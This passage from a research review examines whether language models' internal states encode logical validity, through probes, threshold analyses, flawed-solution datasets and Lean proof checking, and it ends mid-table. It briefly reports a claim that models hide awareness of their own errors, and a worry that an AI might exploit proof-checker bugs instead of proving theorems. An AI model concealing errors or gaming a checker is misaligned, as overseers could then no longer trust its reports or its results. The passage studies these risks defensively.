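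Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average state in the plausibility task from the average state in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the state at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 35 to 7 percentage points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many errors, spread more evenly. For Qwen3-14B, they report a rise from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure matches the model's accuracy with written reasoning and may be a copying error.

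The researchers suggest that models confuse the two concepts because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, and so true conclusions. They haven't tested this explanation.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B on 600 arguments, made by writing each of 30 proof structures, with 8 to 16 steps, in 20 subject areas. For each argument, they showed the model the premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, once with the right conclusion and once with a wrong one. The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its answers contained no information about validity.

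A linear probe on the model's hidden states nevertheless distinguished valid conclusions from foils. The researchers fitted it to 29 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for all 30. The AUROC was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 for every structure. By layer, the AUROC was no more than 0.60 in the first few layers and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. A classifier based on word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached 0.759, and one based on a separate text-encoding model reached 0.642.

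A language model wrote the original foils by making one change to each conclusion. Those foils might have a recognisable style, so the researchers added 503 that a program produced by fixed rules. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 503 too. The table shows how well the probe separated each type of foil from the valid conclusions.

| Change to the conclusion | Foils | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Negated by a rule | 329 | 0.994 |
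| "Not" added or removed by a language model | 527 | 0.985 |
| "Some" changed to "all" | 106 | 0.975 |
| Roles swapped within a sentence | 46 | 0.917 |
| Parts swapped between two clauses | 27 | 0.864 |
| One name or object replaced | 68 | 0.76–0.81 |

The most informative foils are the 73 with swapped roles or parts, because they use almost the same words as the valid conclusions. For example, "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" becomes "the module builds successfully and CI marks the application as tested". (CI is software that tests code automatically.) The probe's AUROC on these foils was 0.897, so it was detecting more than particular words.

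Over three-quarters of the foils differ from the valid conclusion by a negation, so a probe may be able to recognise many of them without using the premises. To test this, the researchers ran the model on the conclusions alone and fitted a new probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.817. When they paired each conclusion with the premises of a different argument, the AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.962 for the right premises. Much of the probe's success therefore came from the conclusions themselves. For negated conclusions, a probe without the premises reached 0.933.

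Removing the premises reduced the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592 for the foils with swapped roles. This is the best evidence in the study that the hidden states combine the conclusion with its premises, but it doesn't show that the model follows the proof. If the premises repeatedly link "module" with "tested", a probe could reject the wrong pairing by matching phrases, and a comparison based only on shared words wouldn't detect this shortcut. A stricter foil would repeat phrases from the premises but reverse an inference, for example by concluding "A" from "if A then B" and "B".

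### A threshold in the wrong place

The model's states distinguished valid conclusions from foils, but it always answered YES because the logit margin was above zero for every question. Villuri and colleagues found that the margin also distinguished valid conclusions from foils, with an AUROC of 0.887. The made-up values below show how the margin can differ between the two groups while staying above zero.

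| Conclusion | Logit margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 3.8 | YES | YES |
| valid | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| foil | 2.8 | YES | NO |
| foil | 2.0 | YES | NO |

Every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every foil, so the AUROC is 1, but the model answers YES to all four. The average margin is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. This distance, the *threshold offset*, was 4.6 standard deviations in Qwen3-0.6B.

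The researchers tried to correct the answers by choosing a new threshold on 29 proof structures and applying it to the remaining one. The best threshold was about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold, but using it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Showing the model four worked examples also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples mainly corrected the threshold, since they reduced the offset to 0.01 standard deviations but barely changed the AUROC of the margin, from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold could.

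The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, so the offset isn't a result of training the model to be agreeable. The threshold was less of a problem for larger models, as the table shows.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
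| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. In both models, the probe was only about 0.01 better than the margin. Therefore, the model's output scores already contained most of what a probe could find, and researchers who report hidden knowledge need to compare their probe with the margin as well as with the model's answers.

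The offset also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers varied the wording, answer labels and order of the options for five models. In the 90 settings with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some decline is inevitable, because a large enough offset makes every answer the same. The AUROC of the margin changed much less than accuracy did, so the ranking of conclusions was fairly consistent across wordings. But the boundary between valid and invalid shifted, so a threshold fitted to one wording worked less well for another, with accuracy between 63% and 75% when the two offsets differed by two standard deviations.

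Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. The margin almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, and changing the threshold cannot correct this.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance.

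| Explanation | Logit margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscalibrated:** the information reaches the output, but the threshold is wrong | high AUROC | usually high | a new threshold |
| **Concealed:** the information is in the hidden states but doesn't reach the margin | about 0.5 | high AUROC | access to the hidden states |
| **Absent:** neither measure finds the information | low AUROC | low AUROC | nothing that only changes how researchers read the model |

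On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B mostly fit the "miscalibrated" case. It also partly fit the "concealed" case, since the probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. The name "absent" is too strong for the last case, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would find. The reversed ranking with arbitrary labels doesn't fit any of the three cases.

To remove plausibility entirely, the researchers built a second task about an ant on a grid. The ant starts at (0, 0) and makes several moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to determine whether it ends at a given position. The wrong positions were the correct end positions of other sequences with the same number of moves, so the position alone could not be used to tell whether it was right. A probe given only the position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

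Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For sequences of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so neither detected much. For two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than on the logic task, and the margin is close to chance, so this looks more like concealment than miscalibration. The probe could still reach 0.704 without detecting the exact end position. If it detected only whether the ant had gone mostly left or right, it could reject (1, −1) when the correct answer was (−3, 2).

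These much lower scores are a reason not to treat 0.964 as a measure of how well the model computes logical consequence. Plausibility could serve as a clue in the logic task but not in the maze task, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

Another experiment used the more common set-up, in which a model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is correct. In the 4-billion-parameter model, probes reached an AUROC of 0.818 under strict grading, while a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, reached 0.947. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the errors were easy to see. Labelling answers as correct if they contained the right keywords also made the probes look more informative than they were. The hidden states may still contain information about correctness, but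 this kind of experiment can't show that they contain more than the answer does. Asking for a YES or NO about a fixed conclusion avoids this problem, which also affects probes that grade multi-step solutions.

### Equivalent versions of one problem

"Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy" have the same logical consequences, so replacing one with the other shouldn't change a model's answer. Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested this in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using lines of 4 to 1,024 people. The shuffled premises compared each person with the next one in line, and the question was whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem reworded some premises and shuffled the order again.

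With four people, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly for 97% of pairs. With 1,024 people, it answered the original version correctly 77.5% of the time, but it got both versions right for only 56.8% of pairs, exactly one for 32.7%, and neither for 10.5%. Testing only one version would have missed much of this inconsistency.

Some of the disagreement came from randomness in how the models chose their words. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the same prompt twice, its answers agreed 96.4% of the time across all lengths, compared with 87.9% for the two versions. For all six models in the main test, agreement between versions was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than between repeated runs. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 points, while rewording all of them lowered it by a further 9 to 11.

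These failures don't show that the models struggle with long chains of inference. The person at the front appears in only one premise, which puts them ahead of somebody, so that premise alone is enough to answer the question. The models may have had trouble finding it or interpreting its wording.

Written reasoning made the answers far more consistent. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers on 99.4% of pairs with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, consistency fell to 67%, but the researchers had also changed how they chose which premises to reword, so length may not be the only cause.

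Jiang and Zhai also ran a smaller test with longer inferences. The model had to say whether a goal followed from a set of rules about made-up words. Each problem came in two versions, one with rules worded as "if a and b, then c" and the other with the same rules worded as "c holds whenever a and b hold". The table shows how often two of the models got both versions right, both wrong or only one right.

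| Number of rules | GPT-4.1: both right / both wrong / one right | Qwen3.5-27B: both right / both wrong / one right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% / 1.5% / 8.5% | 95.5% / 1.5% / 3.0% |
| 8 | 55.0% / 19.5% / 25.5% | 69.0% / 13.5% / 17.5% |
| 32 | 36.0% / 32.5% / 31.5% | 42.5% / 35.0% / 22.5% |
| 128 | 44.0% / 44.0% / 12.0% | 39.0% / 39.0% / 22.0% |

GPT-4.1 became more consistent as the number of rules rose from 32 to 128, but only because it increasingly gave the same answer to everything. With 128 rules, its two answers agreed 88% of the time, and its accuracy was 50%, which is chance level.

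An equivalent version of a problem also tests only for the shortcuts that it disrupts. In an early version of the line problem, the prompt listed everyone's names in the correct order before giving the premises. A version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on such prompts got at least 99% right on both wordings at every length. Shuffling the list of names reduced its accuracy to 62% on the original wording and 66% on the other. The model had been consistent across wordings because it relied on the order of the list, which both wordings left unchanged.

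### Whether models use what the probes find

Jiang and Zhai studied Qwen3.5-9B, which answered "yes" to 96% of the original questions about lines of up to 32 people. Only 55.5% of its answers were correct, but probes could predict the correct answer from its hidden states with an AUROC of 1.00. The researchers split the logit margin into a default towards "yes", which was the same for every question, and a signal that depended on the problem. The default was 1.58 logits and the signal only 0.63, so the default usually determined the answer. Villuri and colleagues found the same kind of miscalibration in a much smaller model.

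Further training that rewarded correct answers on other relations increased the signal to 3.60 logits, left the default at 1.37, and raised accuracy on the original questions to 87.5%. So training can improve the answers by strengthening the signal, whereas a new threshold only compensates for the default.

Miscalibration doesn't explain the errors on longer problems, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and it fell too. At layer 26 of the untrained model, the AUROC on reworded problems dropped from 0.98 with 16 people to 0.75 with 64 and 0.54 with 256. Each figure comes from only 30 pairs of problems, and the answer may have been readable elsewhere in the model. High AUROCs on short problems also don't show that one threshold works for both wordings, which a consistent reading would require.

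Showing that the model uses the information requires a causal test, such as editing hidden states, which Villuri and colleagues did not do. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava apply causal tests to representations of logical validity in *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026). In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), moving a premise's hidden state along a truth direction also moved the hidden state of a related conclusion along that direction, which suggests that models use such directions when they draw inferences from a text. But the probes' readings also changed when the researchers added sentences that should have made no difference, so the direction doesn't track logical consequence exactly.

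Jiang and Zhai patched late hidden states from the original version of a problem into the reworded version. When the model had answered the two versions differently, this often restored the original answer. But late hidden states may already contain the answer, so the patch doesn't show where the difference between the two versions arose.

Their ablation experiment is more informative. They used patching to choose four attention heads in Qwen3-8B, then disabled them. This removed about 40% of the signal that depended on the problem, while disabling randomly chosen heads removed at most 3%. Accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original problems and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the reworded ones, but agreement between the answers to the two versions rose from 81% to 93%. The answers became more consistent because they depended less on the problem. The experiment shows that these heads help produce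 the correct answer, but the heads could do so by carrying the wording of a single premise, without any inference from the others.

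## Whether a written solution or proof is valid

A written solution is valid only if every step follows from the problem or from earlier steps. Judging a 20-step solution therefore means checking 20 inferences, any of which may depend on a result from many lines earlier. Checking only the final answer is quicker but can mislead, because invalid reasoning occasionally gives a correct answer. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, but the same step would wrongly turn 16/63 into 1/3.

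### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset of 1,001 mathematics solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, so this shortcut always fails on it. The researchers took problems with sound solutions from existing benchmarks and introduced one of four flaws into each solution.

In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he travels between the stops. In a sound solution, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain after the first stop, so he travels 40 − 15 = 25 miles between the stops. The table shows how each flaw could affect this solution. The version with missing reasoning is in the dataset, and the others are illustrations.

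| Flaw | Solutions in the dataset | Effect on the solution about Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The problem no longer gives the position of the second stop, but the solution still subtracts 15. |
| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | The solution subtracts 15 from 40 before working out the 40. |
| Missing reasoning | 228 | The solution goes straight from "40 miles left" to "25 miles between the stops". |
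| Circular reasoning | 256 | The solution asserts that the distance must be 25 because no other value fits the trip. |

Missing reasoning is the most debatable flaw, because textbook proofs leave out steps too. The grading instructions penalise "logical leaps", but none of their six worked examples shows one.

### Nine models and 195 people

Sun and colleagues asked nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, to grade each solution from 0 to 3. They counted a grade below 3 as detecting the flaw. They gave the same instructions to 195 adults in the United States. The table shows the results for the people and five of the models.

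| Grader | Flawed solutions detected |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| People | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, so they could do the mathematics. They also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. A language model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so the nine models might have marked them down because of their style. But when the researchers had the language model imitate the style of the sound solutions, five of the nine still marked down 89 to 99.6% of the resulting solutions.

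The people solved 80.8% of their problems, so they were only about six percentage points worse at detecting flaws than at solving. The table understates how well the models compare with people, because the people saw only grade-school word problems, while the models also graded solutions to competition problems and did worse on those. All the models did poorly at detecting missing reasoning, and people were close to chance. The models detected most of the circular solutions, but many models did poorly on the shuffled ones.

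The models' written reasoning suggests that they often missed flaws because they solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the faulty steps. One solution claimed that 20 of 60 vehicles must be trucks because of a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which does not appear in the solution. The counts of such behaviour are approximate because another language model classified the reasoning, and it agreed with human labels about three-quarters of the time.

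Models trained specifically to score individual steps, called *process reward models*, had similar trouble. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detected 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are the cause. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. An invalid step can get a high score this way, because a strong model can repair a gap or put shuffled steps back in order and still reach the right answer.

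### What the probes separated

Sun and colleagues looked for validity in the hidden states of four open-weight models: GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. They took the hidden state at the last token of each solution, before the model began its evaluation. They then used the model's eventual verdict to sort the solutions into sound ones it accepted, flawed ones it caught and flawed ones it missed.

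Researchers trained a linear probe on GPT-oss-20B's hidden states to distinguish sound solutions the model had accepted from flawed ones it had caught. The probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but it classified fewer than half of the flawed solutions the model had missed as invalid. Adding missed flaws to the training data raised its accuracy on them only to about chance. The researchers conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

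The probes don't support this conclusion. All three sets of solutions have correct answers, so answer correctness can't explain why the probe's output differs between caught and missed flaws. The probe may instead have learned to predict the model's verdict, which matches validity in the probe's training data. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would misclassify every solution whose flaw the model missed.

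The mix of flaws is another possible explanation. The detection rates for GPT-oss-20B imply that about 42% of the flaws it caught were circular solutions, compared with about 4% of those it missed. A language model had written all the circular solutions in a pompous academic style, so the probe could have learned to recognise that style. A probe fitted to shuffled labels performed at chance, but this control can't rule out that the original probe relied on style.

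Sun and colleagues also fitted probes at ten points during the written evaluation. For missed flaws, the average probability of "valid" rose from near 0.5 at the start to above 0.8 just before the verdict. They interpret this as the correct answer gradually overriding the flaw. But a flaw counts as missed only if the model goes on to accept it, so a probe that tracked the emerging verdict would show the same rise.

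The results for individual flaws differ from the averages. For each flaw, the table compares the share of solutions that three of the models rejected with the share that a probe trained on all three sets classified as invalid.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: model / probe | Qwen3-4B: model / probe | Qwen3-235B: model / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% / 97.3% | 88.3% / 95.8% | 100.0% / 98.1% |
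| Missing premise | 68.2% / 66.4% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% / 84.0% | 17.2% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% / 56.9% | 13.7% / 65.5% | 37.5% / 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, and the probe rejected 84.0%. Even if the probe caught every shuffled solution that the model rejected, it also caught about 79% of those the model accepted, assuming the probe's test set had the same mix. So the probe's chance-level average on flaws the model missed probably combines good detection of shuffled steps with poor detection of other flaws. A classifier given only the text might also detect shuffling, for example when a solution begins with "then", so the result doesn't show that the model checks which steps depend on which.

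### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe can suggest that validity is not easy to read from the hidden state, but it can't show that the information is absent, because the hidden state almost surely determines the whole prompt, including any flaws in the solution or proof.

How researchers define a label can determine whether a linear probe finds it. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) notes that redefining a decoding task has turned a nonlinear reading into a linear one. The best-known case is a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at telling whether a square held a black or white piece, but did well when the labels were "the current player's piece" and "the opponent's piece". The label "flawed" could have the same problem because it covers four different defects in this dataset. The probe may also have used hidden states from the wrong tokens,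 since the model could represent an error in the third step at that step's tokens and not at the end.

The failed probes on GPT-oss-20B count against the weaker claim that the model represents validity consistently. A consistent representation would need a single readout that works for every kind of flaw, and none of the probes provided one.

### Patching the final answer

Sun and colleagues tested the influence of the final answer more directly. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, increased the answer by 1 and saved the hidden states at the answer's tokens. They then patched these states into a run on the original solution and let the model write its evaluation. The table shows how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

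| Model | Answer replaced in the text | States patched in all layers | States patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Patching every layer should have almost the same effect as changing the text, because it replaces everything in the answer that later tokens can attend to. The single-layer patches are more specific, because they show that changing the answer's states in just the layer where the probes were most accurate affects the verdict.

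But a wrong answer gives the model a new reason to reject the solution. In one example, GPT-oss-20B had accepted a solution that contained no real argument. After the patch, it rejected the solution because the first term should have been 21*a*⁵ instead of 22*a*⁵, and the excerpt of its evaluation doesn't mention the missing argument. The rate of changed verdicts was also similar for all four flaws, as we'd expect if the models were reacting to the wrong answer each time.

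The patching therefore shows that the verdict depends on the answer, as a good grader's would. It doesn't show that the models had detected the original flaw but accepted the solution because its answer was correct. Deleting the answer instead of falsifying it would be a better test, because any extra rejections would then have to come from the reasoning. The models' grades are stronger evidence for the shortcut than their hidden states are, because the models nearly always reject wrong answers and often accept bad arguments for right ones.

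### Probes for a model's own mistakes

Other studies probe a model while it writes its own solution, but they also label each solution by its final answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether solutions by Qwen2.5-3B would end in a wrong answer. After only the first step, a probe reached 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step reached 0.59. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The researchers conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

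One of their other experiments suggests a simpler explanation, that the probe may mostly measure how hard the problem is for the model. This would also explain why the probe works before any error has occurred. The model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the probe was used to pick the one least likely to be wrong. At least one solution was right for 88% of the problems, but the probe's picks were right for only 62%, compared with 56% for random picks and 75% for the most common answer. A probe that detected errors in individual solutions should have done much better. Wrong solutions did get higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, but this comparison covered only 13 to 24 problems per model.

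Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step at which a solution goes wrong. They had Qwen3 models continue each unfinished solution several times from different points. If no more than 10% of the continuations from some point onwards reached the right answer, they counted the solution as lost there.

A probe trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model, only slightly above the 0.77 of a classifier that used features of the text. The probe rated 81% of solutions ruined partway through as more likely right than wrong. No single probe located the decisive step more accurately than a rule that used only the solution's length. Even a perfect probe of this kind would not detect validity, because the model can recover from an invalid step, and a valid but unhelpful step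 can lead it to a dead end.

### How a proof assistant checks each step

A proof assistant keeps an explicit *proof state*, the list of open goals and their assumptions, so it doesn't need to estimate whether a proof will succeed. The user changes the proof state with commands called *tactics*. Suppose the goal is "*p* and *q*", and the assumptions are hp, a proof of *p*, and hq, a proof of *q*. In Lean, the proof could go as follows.

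| Tactic | Goals still open |
|---|---|
| (start) | *p* and *q* |
| `constructor` (split the goal into its parts) | *p*; *q* |
| `exact hp` | *q* |
| `exact hq` | none |

*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) describes each tactic as a function from proof states to proof states. These include two special states, an empty state with no goals left and an error state. Using `exact hp` at the start would lead to the error state, because `hp` proves only *p*, not "*p* and *q*".

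A proof can also fail because it is incomplete, even if every step is correct. If the user stopped after `exact hp`, *q* would remain unproved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also distinguishes sound tactics from a complete proof. Once no goals remain, a small program called the *kernel* checks the full proof the tactics built, so a bug in a tactic's code can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

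Lean would expose each of the four types of flaw in Sun and colleagues' dataset. A missing premise or a result used before its proof would refer to something not in the list of assumptions. A circular argument would need the goal itself as an assumption, and a missing step would leave a goal open unless a tactic could find the step automatically.

A transformer computes its hidden states with the same arithmetic whether or not the latest step is valid. It has no built-in error state, and no rule limits its hidden states to permitted changes. A model could learn to represent open goals and errors in its hidden states, but the architecture doesn't require it to.

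### Certainty from the checker

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much an outside checker can establish. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of a function called the zeta function has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

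1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks. The proof has 175,187 files and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, written in a different programming language, accepted it in about 28 minutes.

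Independent checkers matter because the kernel can contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in just over three minutes.

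Like any outside check, these make the proof certain without showing that the model's hidden states represented its validity.

This kind of check also takes much less work than it used to. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

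A proof checker doesn't verify that a formal statement means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. The statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a statement but could not accept a proof of it. The post also reports that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all.

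Checking a proof written in ordinary language also requires translating its steps into a formal language. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks such proofs into small changes of proof state and tries to prove each one in Lean. A success counts only if the translation is faithful to the original step. A failure is inconclusive, because the translation may be wrong or Lean may not have found the proof.

### Looking for a proof state inside a model

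Asperti and colleagues asked whether models keep something like a proof state internally, but this is still largely untested. No published probe appears to recover Lean's list of open goals from the hidden states of a theorem-proving model.

The closest evidence comes from transformers trained on logical deduction. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies problems made of facts and rules. These can be solved by *forward chaining*, which starts with the facts and repeatedly adds every conclusion that the rules allow. The paper aligns the states of earlier layers with those of the output layer, then uses a linear probe that needs no further training to read whether each intermediate statement is provable. In models with more layers, the probe agreed more closely with a logic solver on problems of up to six steps. This suggests that the models mark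 statements as proved across the whole problem, much as forward chaining would. But probing alone doesn't show that the models use these marks to reach their answers.

In a test on Lean, a probe could succeed trivially by reading the goals from the model's prompt. This is a risk with the many systems that work one step at a time. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this setup, in which the model sees the current proof state, writes a tactic and gets the checker's response. Models that write a whole proof in one go would be more informative, because they have to work out the goals themselves. Different theorems can also lead to the same proof state, so researchers could check whether the probe's output is the same however the model got there. Lean would supply exact labels for every step, which studies of ordinary written solutions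 lack.

### Training explanations to match a checker

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to train the connection between a model's states and a checker's verdict instead of looking for it afterwards. Their models process a problem, an explanation in ordinary language and a short claim, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. During training, a linear classifier reads the average hidden state over the explanation and predicts the checker's verdict. The training loss is

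L = L_LM + *λ*₁L_claim + *λ*₂L_cons,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_claim penalises wrong claims and L_cons penalises the classifier's errors. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the last two matter.

For the Lean experiment, they trained GPT-2 on 1,000 short proofs, some of which they had broken, for example by substituting the wrong lemma. The classifier performed at chance without the extra loss and was right on all 200 test examples with it. But when they paired a valid proof with an explanation of why it fails, or a broken proof with a favourable explanation, the classifier's output matched the explanation every time. The explanations came from a small pool of prepared sentences, and the classifier had learned to recognise what they claimed rather than whether the proof was valid.

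A classifier that read the proof followed it in 100% of these conflicts. This is closer to detecting validity, but the proofs came from only six templates with seven kinds of error, so the classifier could have learned which patterns Lean accepts. The classifier's success also didn't guarantee that the model's written claims were correct. In the model whose classifier read the explanation, the written claim was right only 64% of the time.

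Ananthula and Kumarappan's clearest causal result comes from a simpler artificial task, not from Lean. They replaced two-layer transformers' hidden states over the explanation with those from another example. When they did this after the first layer, the claim followed the inserted states in 73 to 89% of cases in models trained with the extra loss, compared with 31% in a model trained without it. Replacing the states after the second layer had no effect in any model, because no attention step remained to carry the change to the claim. In the Lean experiment, replacing the explanation's states also affected the claim in models trained without the extra loss, so that result doesn't show that the trained connection guides what the model claims.

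In a further experiment, on computer code, the classifier read properties of a program from the hidden states with 98.6% accuracy, but the model's written explanations were often wrong. For a sorting program, the model correctly labelled the running time as proportional to *n*², where *n* is the length of the list. Its explanation, however, described a program that adds up a list, with a running time proportional to *n*. The explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of the examples reviewed, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

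The mismatch arose partly because the researchers had trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code. They tested whether the extra loss could overcome this, and it could not, even with 10,000 times the weight. The classifier was already perfect after one pass through the data, so the loss had fallen to zero and multiplying it made no difference. They suggest rewarding the model when a checker confirms what it has written, so that training acts directly on the text.

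## Which symbol stands in which position

"B" follows from the premises "if A then B" and "A", but not from "if B then A" and "A". Both arguments contain the same symbols, so a model can tell the valid one from the invalid one only if it represents where each symbol stands as well as which symbols are present.

### The binding problem

The simplest way to turn a sentence into one vector is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose "cats" has the vector (2, 1), "chase" has (4, 0) and "dogs" has (1, 3). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (7, 4), because addition ignores order. Cognitive scientists call the task of attaching each element to its position the *binding problem*.

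Addition can work well where order matters less. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) adds the vectors of two words to predict the vector of their compound, such as "bookstore", for nearly 9,000 compounds. In three commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.772. The best of the paper's six methods, a regression that treats the first and second parts differently, reached 0.868. But addition predicts the same vector for "bookstore" and "storebook". A high cosine similarity can also be misleading. Addition scored 0.891 in the older model BERT, where even unrelated compounds have similar vectors.

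A model could record which word is in which position by storing a separate vector for each combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but learning one of these vectors would not help it learn the others. The *tensor product representation*, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, builds each combination from a vector for the word and a vector for the position.

### Building a tensor product representation

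The elements of a structure are its *fillers*, and their positions are its *roles*. For the subject and object of "cats chase dogs", the construction has four steps:

1. Choose a vector for each filler and each role. Here "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1).
2. Bind each filler to its role with the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. For "cats" as subject, this gives a matrix with the rows (2 × 1, 2 × 0) and (1 × 1, 1 × 0).
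3. Add the matrices.
4. Write the sum out as a list **x** and apply an affine map, **Wx** + **b**, which multiplies the list by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. This converts the list to the length of the network's hidden states.

The table shows the first three steps for both sentences, giving each matrix as two rows.

| Sentence | Subject | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (3, 1), (4, 3) |
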